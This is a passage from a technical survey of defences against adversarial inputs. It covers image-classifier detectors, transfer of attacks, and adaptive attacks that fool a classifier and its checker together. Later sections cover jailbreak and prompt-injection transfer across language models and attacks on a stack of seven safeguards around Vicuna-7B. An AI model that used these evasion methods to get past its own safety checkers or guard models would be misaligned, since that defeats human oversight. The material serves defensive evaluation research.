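This table doesn't give the success rate of an attack on both checkers at once. Measuring that would require another row for inputs made to fool the primary model and both checkers together.

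### Three combinations of weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues, in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested in 2017 whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They gave the attacker full knowledge of each system. For an image x, their attack looked for an altered image x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖x′ − x‖² + c · J(x′)

The first term is the squared distortion. J is a penalty that stays high until the system gives the wrong answer the attacker wants, and c is the weight on that penalty. The researchers drew 100 test images at random from each dataset, excluded those the model misclassified before any attack, and averaged the distortion of the successful attacks.

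| Combination | Images | Distortion that fools one undefended classifier | Distortion that evades the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, with rounding and smoothing | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing, with rounding and smoothing | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| 20 specialist classifiers and a generalist | Handwritten digits | 3.65 | 3.87 |
| Three tamper detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

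In feature squeezing on digits, rounding to pure black and white provided most of the protection. Rounding alone raised the distortion an attack needed to 3.86, and adding smoothing raised it another 23%, to 4.76. Smoothing alone hardly helped, and the largest filter made the attack easier, with a needed distortion of 0.61. The attack on the combination succeeded on every image. He et al. call the distortion very small, but 4.76 is equivalent to flipping 23 of a digit's 784 pixels from black to white.

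On CIFAR-10, evading the combination took less distortion (0.60) than evading rounding alone (0.95). An image that passes the combined check should nearly always keep its false label after rounding, so the search against rounding alone must have missed the smallest possible change. Distortions found by a search are only upper limits on the smallest distortion needed, so a better search could lower any figure in the table. The detector also gave the altered photographs a lower average suspicion score (0.168) than the originals (0.225).

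Mahdieh Abbasi and Christian Gagné had proposed the specialists. For each digit, one specialist learns only the digits that attackers can most easily get it mistaken for, and another learns the rest. The generalist learns all ten. If the generalist picks a digit and every specialist trained on that digit agrees, the system averages the confidence of those classifiers. Otherwise it averages all 21 classifiers, which lowers the confidence. The system treats images with low confidence as suspect. The design depends on attackers being unable to fool all the relevant classifiers at once.

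He and colleagues did so for every image they tried, with confidence above 99.97%, which is the average confidence on ordinary digits. This took 6% more distortion than fooling a single classifier at its usual confidence. The preprint of *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) had reported an increase of 81%, but for an attack that had to win every vote without having to reach a set confidence. Most of the apparent benefit disappeared when both systems had to be confidently wrong.

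### The matrix for three detectors

The last combination used three detectors that weren't designed to work together: Gong's, Metzen's and one from Reuben Feinman's group. Feinman's detector estimates how typical an image's activations are in the network's last hidden layer. Warren He and colleagues combined the three under the veto rule, then merged them with the primary model using Carlini and Wagner's formula, replacing its single detector logit with the highest of the three.

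Joint evasion then took an average distortion of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the network without detectors. Spread over the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, 0.18 comes to about 0.003 per value, which is less than one step in an 8-bit image. To find out why the veto helped so little, the researchers also attacked each detector separately and ran the results on the other two:

| Inputs made against | Fool Gong's | Fool Metzen's | Fool Feinman's |
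|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Each rate comes from at most 100 images, so it could be off by up to ten points. Chance could explain the difference between 43% and 51%, but not the much larger one between 96% and 21%.

He et al. attribute the asymmetry to Feinman's detector being the weakest of the three. Evading Gong's detector takes a larger change to the image, which usually evades Feinman's as well, but the smaller change that evades Feinman's is seldom enough to evade Gong's. Adding Feinman's detector to Gong's would therefore stop only 4% of the inputs made against Gong's, while adding Gong's to Feinman's would stop 79% of those made against Feinman's.

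Gong's and Metzen's detectors each stopped about half of the inputs made against the other, so they looked like a more promising pair. But the attack on all three at once still needed only an imperceptible change. The matrix has no row for the undefended network, so it doesn't show how many static attacks each detector would let through.

### Why inputs transfer

Szegedy and colleagues noticed transfer when they named adversarial examples. A change computed for one network also misled another trained on different data. They suspected that adversarial examples lie in small, improbable pockets scattered among ordinary inputs, which doesn't obviously explain why two networks would have pockets in the same places. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks behave almost linearly. Linear models trained on the same task arrive at similar weights, so a change in one direction misleads them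 all.

In 2016, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues found that adversarial examples also transfer between different kinds of model, for instance from a support vector machine to a neural network. Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, take this as a sign that neither linearity nor nonlinearity is the root cause. The models do share a task, and if they all perform it well, their boundaries between categories must lie in roughly similar places.

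In 2017, Tramèr and co-workers found that adversarial examples fill large connected regions extending in many directions, and that examples from regions with more dimensions transfer more often. When two models both have large regions, those regions are likely to overlap. According to Głuch and colleagues, Tramèr's group also suggested that adversarial examples transfer between any two models that are accurate but fragile, then showed that they can fail to transfer when the models belong to different classes. Using a different type of model as the checker may therefore reduce transfer, but Papernot's results suggest that this is unreliable.

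Andrew Ilyas and colleagues offered another explanation in 2019. Photographs contain faint patterns that reliably predict the category but that people don't use. A network trained for accuracy learns these patterns, and an attacker can fool it by altering only them. To test this, the researchers slightly altered training images so that an existing network put each one in a different category, then labelled each image with that category. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", although a person would still see a dog. A new network trained only on these images recognised ordinary photographs far better than chance.

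The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that really distinguish cats from dogs. Two classifiers trained on similar photographs will both tend to learn these patterns, whatever their architecture. This explanation fits a tamper detector less well, because a detector learns to separate altered images from clean ones and may rely on other patterns.

### Gradients that point the same way

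Ambra Demontis and co-workers (2019) looked for measurable properties that predict whether an attack created using one model will transfer to another, the target. Transfer is more likely when small changes to an input strongly affect the target, when the gradients of the two models point in similar directions, and when the first model's error varies smoothly, so that the attack doesn't depend on that model's quirks.

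Adam and colleagues measured the size and direction of gradients in small digit classifiers. Networks with larger gradients were easier to attack, even when their designs were otherwise alike. To study direction, the researchers inserted autoencoders at up to three points in a classifier called LeNet: before the input, after the first layer and after the second. They attacked the version with all three and ran the altered images on the others. The results for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which fooled the attacked version 97.7% of the time, were:

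| Autoencoders in the tested version | Cosine between its gradients and those of the attacked version | Altered images that fooled it |
|---|---|---|
| Input and second layer | 0.77 | 95.9% |
| Input and first layer | 0.73 | 89.2% |
| Input only | 0.65 | 77.5% |
| First and second layers | 0.25 | 0.3% |
| Second layer only | 0.22 | 0.3% |
| First layer only | 0.19 | 0.2% |

The correlation between the cosine and the transfer rate is 0.997, but the six versions fall into two clusters, so the correlation mostly reflects whether a version had an autoencoder at the input. Better evidence comes from 16 pairs of networks that the researchers trained, eight to have parallel gradients and eight to have perpendicular ones. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular pairs.

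A transfer rate near zero is weak evidence of how hard it would be to attack both models at once. By the linear formula in the previous section, if the cosine is 0.2, the shortest change that crosses both boundaries is only 1.29 times as long as the shortest change that crosses one.

### A checker that seldom made the same mistake

Adam and colleagues also built a checker that relies on low transfer. They paired LeNet with a triplet network, which trains on three images at a time, two from one category and one from another. It learns to place the two matching images close together and the third further away. To label a new digit, the network compares it with 50 random training examples from each category and converts the similarities into probabilities.

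The checker compares the two models' probabilities for the category k that LeNet considers most likely:

Δ = |p_LeNet(k) − p_triplet(k)|

The checker rejects the image if Δ is 0.4 or more. It can therefore reject an altered image that fools both networks, if they make different mistakes. For example, if LeNet classifies an altered 3 as an 8 and the triplet network classifies it as a 5, the checker detects the disagreement. The relevant transfer rate for this design counts only the images on which the triplet network largely agrees with LeNet's false label.

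Of the images altered by the sign method to fool LeNet, 1,060 also fooled the triplet network, but only 70 got past the checker. A checker trained in a different way can catch most of what a static attacker sends, even when the altered images often fool both networks. However, its false-alarm rate was high, at between 9% and 10% of unaltered digits, roughly the share on which the two networks disagreed.

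The researchers then attacked the checker together with a LeNet equipped with autoencoders, again using Carlini and Wagner's merged function. The strongest attack fooled LeNet on 70% of images and reduced the checker's accuracy on altered images to 63.5%. They subtracted 63.5 from 70 and concluded that fewer than 7% of the images fooled both. But that is the smallest overlap the two figures allow. The overlap could be as large as 36.5%, the share of images the checker got wrong. If the checker's accuracy refers only to images that had fooled LeNet, about 26% of all images fooled both.

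Their experiments with autoencoders alone show more clearly how low transfer can mislead. Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled an undefended LeNet on 99% of images. When the attack ignored the autoencoders, it fooled the version that had them on only 1.4% of images, but when the researchers attacked that version directly, the rate was 97.7%. For a version that switched autoencoders on and off at random, attacking directly raised the rate from 14% to 98.4%. The researchers explain that an iterative attack can alternate between two models, taking a step against one and then the other. Even if the gradients are perpendicular, so that neither step helps with the other model, the image can end up fooling both.

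A high transfer rate is strong evidence that a checker adds little, because attackers who fool the first classifier often evade the checker without targeting it. If the rate is low, attackers have to target the checker deliberately, but they may still succeed.

### Requests that get past several language models

For language models, researchers mostly measure the transfer of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran the same 10,329 hostile inputs on 20 open models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They collected ten answers to each input from every model, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it was. An input's strength against a model is the average score of the ten answers, and the input succeeds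 if at least one answer scores 0.5 or higher.

The researchers also measured how similarly two models represent ordinary text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in each model, then checked how much the two models' lists agreed. Across the 380 ordered pairs of models, the more similar two models were, the better an input's strength against one predicted its success against the other. Transfer varied among dissimilar pairs but was never weak between highly similar ones. When the researchers made three pairs of models more alike through further training, transfer increased, which suggests that similarity is a cause of it.

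Transfer was much rarer between successive generations of Google's Gemma models. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used an automated search to collect attacks on each of four generations, then ran each collection on the other three. The attacks produced a harmful answer 12.3% to 33.7% of the time on the model they were made against, and 1.4% to 7.9% of the time on the others.

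These percentages are shares of all the attacks in a collection, including those that failed against the model they were made for, so they are lower than transfer rates as defined above. Attacks made against Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time on Gemma 3 and 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4. Even if every attack that succeeded on Gemma 4 had also worked on Gemma 3, the transfer rate would be about 7%.

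The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Mitra's search adapted its attacks to one model, so the attacks may have relied on weaknesses peculiar to that model. Angell and colleagues used a fixed set of general strategies and gave each input ten chances to succeed. Mitra's results are also tentative, because the study used three runs per model and a small judge model. A larger model confirmed 74% of the judge's "harmful" verdicts that were checked.

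Both studies found that the definition of success can inflate the measured transfer rate. Between 44% and 46% of the attacks that Mitra transferred to Gemma 3 got an answer instead of a refusal, but only 4.5% to 6.7% got a harmful answer. Counting every non-refusal as a success would have overstated transfer by a factor of 6 to 16 across the matrix. Angell and colleagues also report that weaker judges often count harmless answers as successes.

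*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses attacks collected from people. In a public competition, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models by hiding instructions in material that an AI agent would read, such as an e-mail or a web page. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several companies' models. But 95 attacks that succeeded against Qwen, whose parameters are public, failed on every closed model. The researchers caution that transfer may look more common than it is, because participants could see what worked on one model and adjust it for another.

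### When an attack on one model fails on the next

Earlier studies found little or no transfer of altered images between vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, although text attacks do transfer between language models. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) try to explain this difference by distinguishing between changing a model's input and changing its internal representation of that input.

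Suppose a network computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the list of activations for input x and w is a list of weights. For any invertible matrix Q, a second network with activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw computes the same function, so any input that fools one network fools the other. But adding the same δ to each network's activations changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the δ that most damages the first network has on average about √(2/(πH)) as large an effect on the second, or 1.2% when H is 4,096, and half the time it pushes the output the other way.

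The experiments fit this distinction. The researchers trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Changes to the pixels worked almost as well on the other networks as on the ones attacked, while changes to the activations seldom worked elsewhere. Language models from different developers behaved the same way. Attacks on internal representations did carry over between 13 versions of one Llama model, which had been further trained in different ways but still had nearly identical activations.

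In the vision-language models that Gupta and colleagues tested, a separate component translates the picture into activations for the language model. Each model's component does this differently, so altering a picture acts much like changing the activations. Text doesn't pass through such a component. The researchers made text attacks against two of the models and tested them on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and attacks seemed to transfer better between models built on the same language model. These results may not hold for models that instead process pictures and text together from the start.

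These findings favour a guard model that represents text differently from the primary model. Further training a copy of the primary model is a convenient way to make a guard, but the copy's activations may stay so similar that even attacks on internal representations carry over. Angell and colleagues argue that their results support using external checkers such as Constitutional Classifiers, since retraining the primary model doesn't remove the shared weakness. However, a guard model is also a language model, and all these measurements concern transfer from one primary model to another. A 2026 matrix of seven safeguards separately measures whether inputs that evade one safeguard also evade another.

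## Testing a checker against an attacker who knows about it

A low transfer rate doesn't show whether an attacker who targets both classifiers would succeed. To find out, an evaluator has to carry out that attack. For image classifiers, Carlini and Wagner worked through three tests, one for each level of attacker knowledge, in order, because each result determines whether the next test is worth running.

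### Three tests in order

The evaluator starts with a static attack on the primary model alone, using the strongest attack known, and counts how many of the resulting images the checker flags. Carlini and Wagner used their own attack, which minimises the squared distortion plus c times a penalty. The penalty is

max(M(x′), −κ)

M(x′) is the largest logit among the other categories minus the logit of the false category the attacker wants. It is negative when the false category has the largest logit. The penalty stops falling when that logit exceeds the next largest by κ, so a larger κ produces images that the model mislabels with more confidence. The attack tries different values of the weight c to find a suitable one.

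A checker that fails this test will also fail against better-informed attackers, since they can send the same images. Passing shows only that the checker recognises the images this attack produces when the attacker isn't trying to hide them from it.

Next, the evaluator attacks both models together with full access to the checker's parameters. This requires an objective, a formula whose value is low when the primary model gives the wrong label and the checker accepts the image. If the checker is a separate detection network, the evaluator can take the objective from the merged classifier with its extra "reject" category. If the attack succeeds, it proves that an image can evade both models, and the average distortion shows how much an attacker has to change the image. If it fails, there may be no such image within the allowed distortion, or the search may have missed it.

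In the last test, the attacker doesn't know the checker's parameters. The evaluator splits the training data in half, trains a copy of the checker on each half, attacks one copy with full access, and tests the resulting images on the other. Carlini and Wagner consider this test informative only for a checker that passed the static test and failed the joint one. If the images also fool the second copy, secrecy doesn't protect the checker, but if they don't, an attack using a better substitute might still work. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so such attacks usually can't refute a claim of robustness below about 50%.

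Evaluators normally try several attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) suggests scoring each image by the attack that worked best on it. Suppose two attacks each fool a system on 50 of 100 images. Reporting either attack alone gives a success rate of 50%, but if they work on different images, an attacker who tries both succeeds on all 100.

The rate also needs a clear denominator. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) starts with images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack and distinguishes three rates: how often the attack fools the classifier, how often the detector accepts an image that fooled the classifier, and how often both happen. If an attack fools the classifier on 60% of images and the detector accepts half of those, the detector's miss rate is 50% and the joint evasion rate is 30%.

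### Ten detectors under one attack

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors, from seven papers, on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They couldn't get code for seven of the detectors, even on request, so they rebuilt those. Three of the ten use principal component analysis (PCA), which rewrites an image as a sum of fixed patterns, called components, ordered by how much the training images vary along each.

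| Detector | Result against the static attack | Result against the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "outlier" category (Grosse) | Caught 98.5% on digits | Attack always succeeded; distortion on digits rose from 2.05 to 2.26 |
| Separate network (Gong) | Caught 98% on digits | Attack always succeeded; distortion on digits rose to 2.31 |
| Network reading activations (Metzen) | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Distortion on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.169 to 0.227 |
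| PCA of the image (Hendrycks and Gimpel) | Worked on digits, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded by changing only the leading components |
| Classifier given only leading components (Bhagoji) | No separate result | Easier to fool than almost any ordinary convolutional network |
| PCA of activations (Li and Li) | First stage caught 62% on digits, with 37% false alarms | Had already failed |
| Statistical test on batches (Grosse) | Missed batches of 100 digits | Had already failed |
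| Density of activations (Feinman) | Worked on digits, not on CIFAR-10 | Distortion on digits rose to 3.81 |
| Random dropout (Feinman) | Caught 75% on digits and 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success; distortion rose to 3.68 on digits and 1.1 on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring (Li and Li) | Corrected 80% of low-confidence attacks | No increase in distortion |

Grosse's extra category caught 98.5% of the altered digits in the static test, and the model labelled half of the rest correctly. But when the attackers used the model's parameters, every attempt succeeded, with only 10% more distortion than an undefended network required. Hiding the parameters hardly helped, since images made against a substitute model fooled the hidden one 98% of the time. Their average distortion was 5.3, compared with 5.1 for an undefended model attacked the same way.

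Metzen's detector shows why the static attack has to be strong. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that it caught 99% of images from simple attacks such as the sign method. The best version they could train caught 81% of images from their own attack and flagged more than a quarter of ordinary photographs. Grosse's batch test needed only 50 inputs to detect an attack in most of the original experiments, but it couldn't detect Carlini and Wagner's attack in a batch of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

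The designs that used another neural network (or extra layers) as the detector did worst. This didn't surprise Carlini and Wagner. If an attacker can find an image that fools one network, there is little reason to expect that adding a detector will stop them.

### What held up better, and why digits misled

The strongest detector relied on dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network. The system runs the network repeatedly on the same image, with different parts switched off each time, and measures how much the outputs vary:

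U(x) = mean of ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖mean of F_r(x)‖²

F_r(x) is the list of category probabilities from one random run. U(x) is zero if every run agrees, and the detector rejects the image if U(x) exceeds a threshold. Evading it took about five times the usual distortion on CIFAR-10, although people still couldn't see the change. The attacker doesn't know which parts of the network dropout will switch off, so the altered image has to fool nearly every random version. Carlini and Wagner compare this to making an image that transfers to an unknown network. Dropout was the only defence they did not consider completely broken, but it takes more computation, since they ran the network 30 times per image.

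Feinman's other detector, which looks for atypical activations, did better on digits, where it forced the attacker to make changes that people could begin to notice. But on CIFAR-10, it rated the altered photograph as more typical than the original in 80% of cases, even though the attacker had not tried to evade it.

One reason for such differences is how the digit images are made. Each digit sits in the middle of a 28-by-28 grid, so the pixels along the border are nearly always black. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that altered digits have unusual coefficients on the last principal components. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border, where the last 74 components are concentrated. Those components account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training images, so even a faint mark on the border stands out. An attacker can avoid this signal by leaving the border unchanged. CIFAR-10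 photographs have no empty border, and the detector showed no difference between altered and original ones.

The evaluation of Bhagoji's defence was misleading in another way, because it used too weak a baseline. Fooling a simple network that used only the first 25 components took nearly three times as much distortion as fooling the same network with all 784. But an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was more accurate and harder to fool than the defended one.

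### How a test flatters a checker

Almost no papers on new defences tested them against adaptive attacks in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did in 2020. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, including five that can reject inputs. Using only known techniques, they reduced the accuracy of every defence to well below the published figure. They contacted all the teams before publishing, and twelve replied, all confirming the attacks. The original tests had mostly failed in one of three ways.

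Weak attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. One defence trained a group of networks to disagree about the wrong categories. Its developers reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images altered by up to 0.01 per pixel value, but their main attacks took only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut the accuracy to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack from new starting points and then adding a different kind of attack brought it to zero. The developers had tried many attacks, but three were nearly identical, so the number of attacks was weak evidence that the defence worked.

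A detector can also learn to recognise patterns typical of common attacks. A detector from Roth's group adds random noise to an image and measures how much this reduces the lead of the model's top category. Attacks that minimise the change to the image stop just past a category boundary, where noise easily changes the label. Attacks that maximise the error go far beyond the boundary, leaving the model unusually confident. The detector catches both kinds, and the group reported a detection rate of 71%.

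To evade it, Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary image x_t from another category and altered x until the model produced nearly the same logits for both, by minimising

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

The attack produced images with ordinary logits, and therefore ordinary confidence, so the detector caught only 17% of them. When the attack also averaged over random noise at each step, the detector caught none of the images and the classifier misclassified all of them.

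An adaptive attack can fail because its objective is badly chosen. Carlini and Wagner first attacked the dropout detector with the merged classifier that had worked on Gong's, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. An evaluator who stopped there might have reported partial robustness to an adaptive attack. The attack struggled because U(x) depends on probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, so no weight c suited the whole search. Carlini and Wagner then held several random versions of the network fixed and searched for an image that fooled all of them, which worked 98% of the time.

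Yin's group made a subtler error in testing their system, which has a separate detector for each category. If the classifier labels an image "cat", only the cat detector has to accept it. Their attack rewarded changes that convinced any detector except the one for the true category, so it could change the image to fool the dog detector while the classifier labelled it "cat". Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one false category at a time and tried to fool both the classifier and that category's detector. With 5% false alarms, this reduced the system's accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%. A second version of the system fell from 55% to 37%. Tramèr's group had expected this defence to survive, and it did keep some robustness.

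Adding terms to an attack's objective can make the attack weaker. A system from Hu's group rejects an image if noise changes the model's output too much, or if an attack needs too many steps to change the image's label. Its developers attacked it with a sum of four terms, only the first of which had an adjustable weight. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an image that the model confidently mislabelled, then moved it in a straight line back towards the original until it passed both checks. The system detected none of the resulting images, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to zero.

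Most strong attacks follow the gradient, so a defence can stop them by making the gradient useless, even if the classifier's errors remain. One network kept only the largest activations in each layer and set the rest to zero, which made its output jump after tiny changes to the image. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image to recover the general slope. Accuracy under attack fell from 13% to 0% for the standard version and from 50% to 0.16% for a version also trained on attacks.

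Some developers hide gradients by accident. A group of networks built on error-correcting codes had a reported accuracy of 57% under attack, largely because its final calculation was numerically unstable. Removing a few unnecessary operations and running a more thorough search brought the accuracy below 5%. SafetyNet's rounding step also leaves attackers without a useful gradient, so a test based on gradients alone would be weak evidence of its security.

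### Signs that the attack has failed

If an attack fails even with no limit on distortion, an evaluator should suspect the attack before crediting the checker, because an attacker who can replace the whole input should always succeed. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the developers' own attack on a speech recognition detector sometimes failed in this way. The detector transcribes part of a recording and compares the result with the corresponding part of the full transcript. A rebuilt version of the attack succeeded every time, with a median distortion of 46 on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for a system without the detector.

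An adaptive attack that does no better than a static one is also suspicious, since knowing about the defence should help. So is a multi-step attack that does worse than a single-step one. Random noise is worth trying too. One system that combined a classifier with a detector mislabelled 5% to 10% of unaltered digits when given the same image again, because it used random sampling. An attacker could resubmit an image until the system mislabelled it.

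No fixed set of attacks can replace an attack designed for the specific checker. Tramèr and colleagues observe that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. AutoAttack, the leading automated tool at the time, covered four of the thirteen defences they examined and only partly succeeded against two that they broke completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to many systems that reject inputs. An evaluator who changes the checker after the test has to redesign the attack, because an adaptive attack by definition takes the finished defence into account.

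### Checking a claim without attacking

Tramèr proved that a detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a slow classifier robust at ε/2. This theorem can be used to judge a detector's claimed robustness before anyone has found the right attack. It also covers systems that sometimes fail, either by mislabeling or rejecting the original image or by accepting an altered version with a wrong label. The slow classifier can fail on an image only if the original system does, so its failure rate at ε/2 is no higher than the original system's at ε. Tramèr compares the halving of the distance to error-correcting codes. A code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many, by choosing the nearest valid message.

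The converse also has a short proof. Suppose a classifier correctly labels every point within ε/2 of an original image x, and we reject any image if the classifier gives a different label to some point within ε/2 of it. If an altered image within ε of x were accepted with a wrong label, every point within ε/2 of the altered image would have that same label, including the point halfway to x. But the halfway point is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier must label it correctly, which is a contradiction.

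To apply the theorem, Tramèr added up each published detector's claimed false-alarm rate, miss rate and ordinary error rate, then subtracted the total from 100% to get the lowest accuracy under attack that those rates imply. A 2021 detector by Raghuram's group had claimed rates of 20%, 19% and 5% on CIFAR-10 against attacks with a distortion of up to 4. These rates imply at least 56% accuracy, so by the theorem there would be a slow classifier with the same accuracy at a distortion of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

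| Detector | Images | Allowed change | Accuracy the claim implies | Best known classifier at half the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse | Digits | 0.5 per pixel | At least 98% | 94% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | Distortion 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | Distortion 2.9 | At least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram | CIFAR-10 | Distortion 4.0 | At least 56% | 10% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel value | At least 66% | 79% |

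The claims made for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any known. Most of the developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks and treated the result as a measure of general robustness. Some had also allowed unreasonably large changes. On digits, Raghuram's group claimed robustness up to a distortion of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest example of a different digit, so an attacker allowed that much distortion can turn one digit into another.

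Roth's detector was one of the two whose claims looked plausible, but the attack that matched ordinary logits had already evaded it every time. The check can therefore expose a claim that is probably too good to be true, but passing it is not evidence that a detector is secure.

A detector that fails the check could still, in principle, be as good as claimed if the slow classifier's long search made robust classification much easier. Tramèr saw no sign that it does. Classifiers trained on attacks resist them on all of their CIFAR-10 training images but fail on new images, which suggests that they need more data.

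The theorem also requires a measure of distance for which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The usual measure for adversarial patches, which are conspicuous stickers placed in a scene, doesn't meet this condition. The calculation is also impossible if a paper reports only the area under the curve (AUC), which averages a detector's performance over all thresholds.

### Detectors published since 2025

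Researchers now commonly attack the classifier and detector together, as in the tests of *GraphRectify* (2026), a method for moving a detector from one network to another. But these attacks may still be weak. *USAD* (2026) describes an attack that maximises the classifier's error minus the detector's statistic, with no weight to balance the two. If one is much larger, the attack may neglect the other, as Tramèr and colleagues suspected of the four-term objective. *A Few Large Shifts* includes a weight and uses smooth approximations in place of detector steps that would block the gradient.

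New tests still produce lower detection rates for older detectors. *SpaNN* (2025) presents a detector for adversarial patches, along with an attack designed to evade it, and also tests that attack on earlier detectors. The attack reduced the detection rates of two of them, Jedi and Themis, well below what their developers had reported for adaptive attacks, although it wasn't tuned to evade either one. SpaNN did better. As the attack became harder to detect, it lost its effect on the primary model faster than SpaNN's detection rate fell. But SpaNN's own developers designed the attack, and an outside team might find a stronger one.

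*Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) retested AmI, a detector for image classifiers that an earlier study had found failed against Carlini and Wagner's attack. It generated 6,705 altered images and confirmed the weakness at AmI's default setting. Changing one setting to 5 raised the detection rate to 100% under the earlier study's conditions. The researchers conclude that AmI's high detection rate comes from tuning that setting. The result doesn't support the claim that AmI is robust, because the attack wasn't adapted to the new setting.

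The most direct evidence on using a second model comes from *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026). Its checker, called a verifier, starts as a copy of the primary model and then learns to recover the correct label from images designed to fool both models. The system rejects an image if the verifier gives too little probability to the category the primary model chose. The thresholds are set for about 5% false alarms.

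They attacked the pair with full knowledge and counted how often an image that fooled the primary model also got past the verifier.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | STL-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 8/255 per pixel value, attack used in training | 57% | 57% | 51% |
| Up to 8/255 per pixel value, two other attacks | 57–58% | 56–57% | 51% |
| Euclidean distortion up to 3.0 | 96% | 95% | 38% |

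Vashagh and Razavi-Far report that the verifier did substantially better than older kinds of detector when they attacked each detector directly under the per-pixel limit. They attribute most of the gain to training on adaptive attacks. More than half of the attacks still got through. The rates for the three per-pixel attacks are almost identical, but all three search in similar ways, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they searched differently. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the standard Carlini and Wagner recommended, the verifier caught 22% of these attacks on CIFAR-10.

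The Euclidean attack on CIFAR-10 was more damaging. At a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary photographs, the verifier flagged only 2.7% of the attacked ones, so an attacked image was less likely to be flagged than a harmless one. This may be partly because the attack could make larger changes. Changing every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 photograph by 8/255 has a Euclidean norm of about 1.7, well below the 3.0 this attack was allowed.

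By Tramèr's calculation, the per-pixel result on CIFAR-10 implies an accuracy of at least 30% under these attacks, because the verifier's false alarms (5.6%), its misses (57.2%) and the primary model's ordinary errors (7.0%) add up to about 70%. The best classifier of 2021 reached 79% against changes half as large, so the claim is plausible, unlike most of the claims made for the earlier detectors.

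## Testing a stack of safeguards around a language model

A chat service usually runs several safeguards at once, so an attacker needs a prompt that gets past all of them. In 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how well seven safeguards around a language model work together. They attacked each one alone, ran the same prompts through all of them, and then attacked the stack as a whole.

### Seven safeguards, one at a time

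The researchers mainly tested safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model from 2023. For each of 100 harmful requests, they ran an automated search for a wording that would get an answer, using information about which safeguard was in place. They ran the search three times with different random choices, for a total of 300 attempts per safeguard, and used a language model to judge whether each answer was harmful. They then repeated the tests with a second kind of automated search, which typically tried 24 wordings per request instead of 720.

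| Safeguard | How it works | Success of first search | Success of second search | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The primary model alone | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds a fixed instruction that makes refusals more likely | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Early-layer probe | Scores the prompt's activations in an early layer | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Looks for unusual text without using a model | 74% | 24% | 8% |
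| Middle-layer probe | Scores the prompt's activations in a middle layer | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks prompts with passages that the primary model finds improbable | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Changes some characters in four copies of the prompt and returns an answer of the majority type, refusal or not | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | Classifies both the prompt and the answer | 3% | 19% | 26% |

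Only the guard model greatly reduced the first search's success rate. The aggregator reduced it to 65%, a small drop but too large to put down to chance. The other five safeguards left it within the margin of error of the unprotected model's rate.

Some of these safeguards do much better against attacks that don't adapt. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt from one fixed attack but none of 100 prompts from the search. Nasr and co-authors found in 2025 that adaptive attacks also defeat many other published defences for language models.

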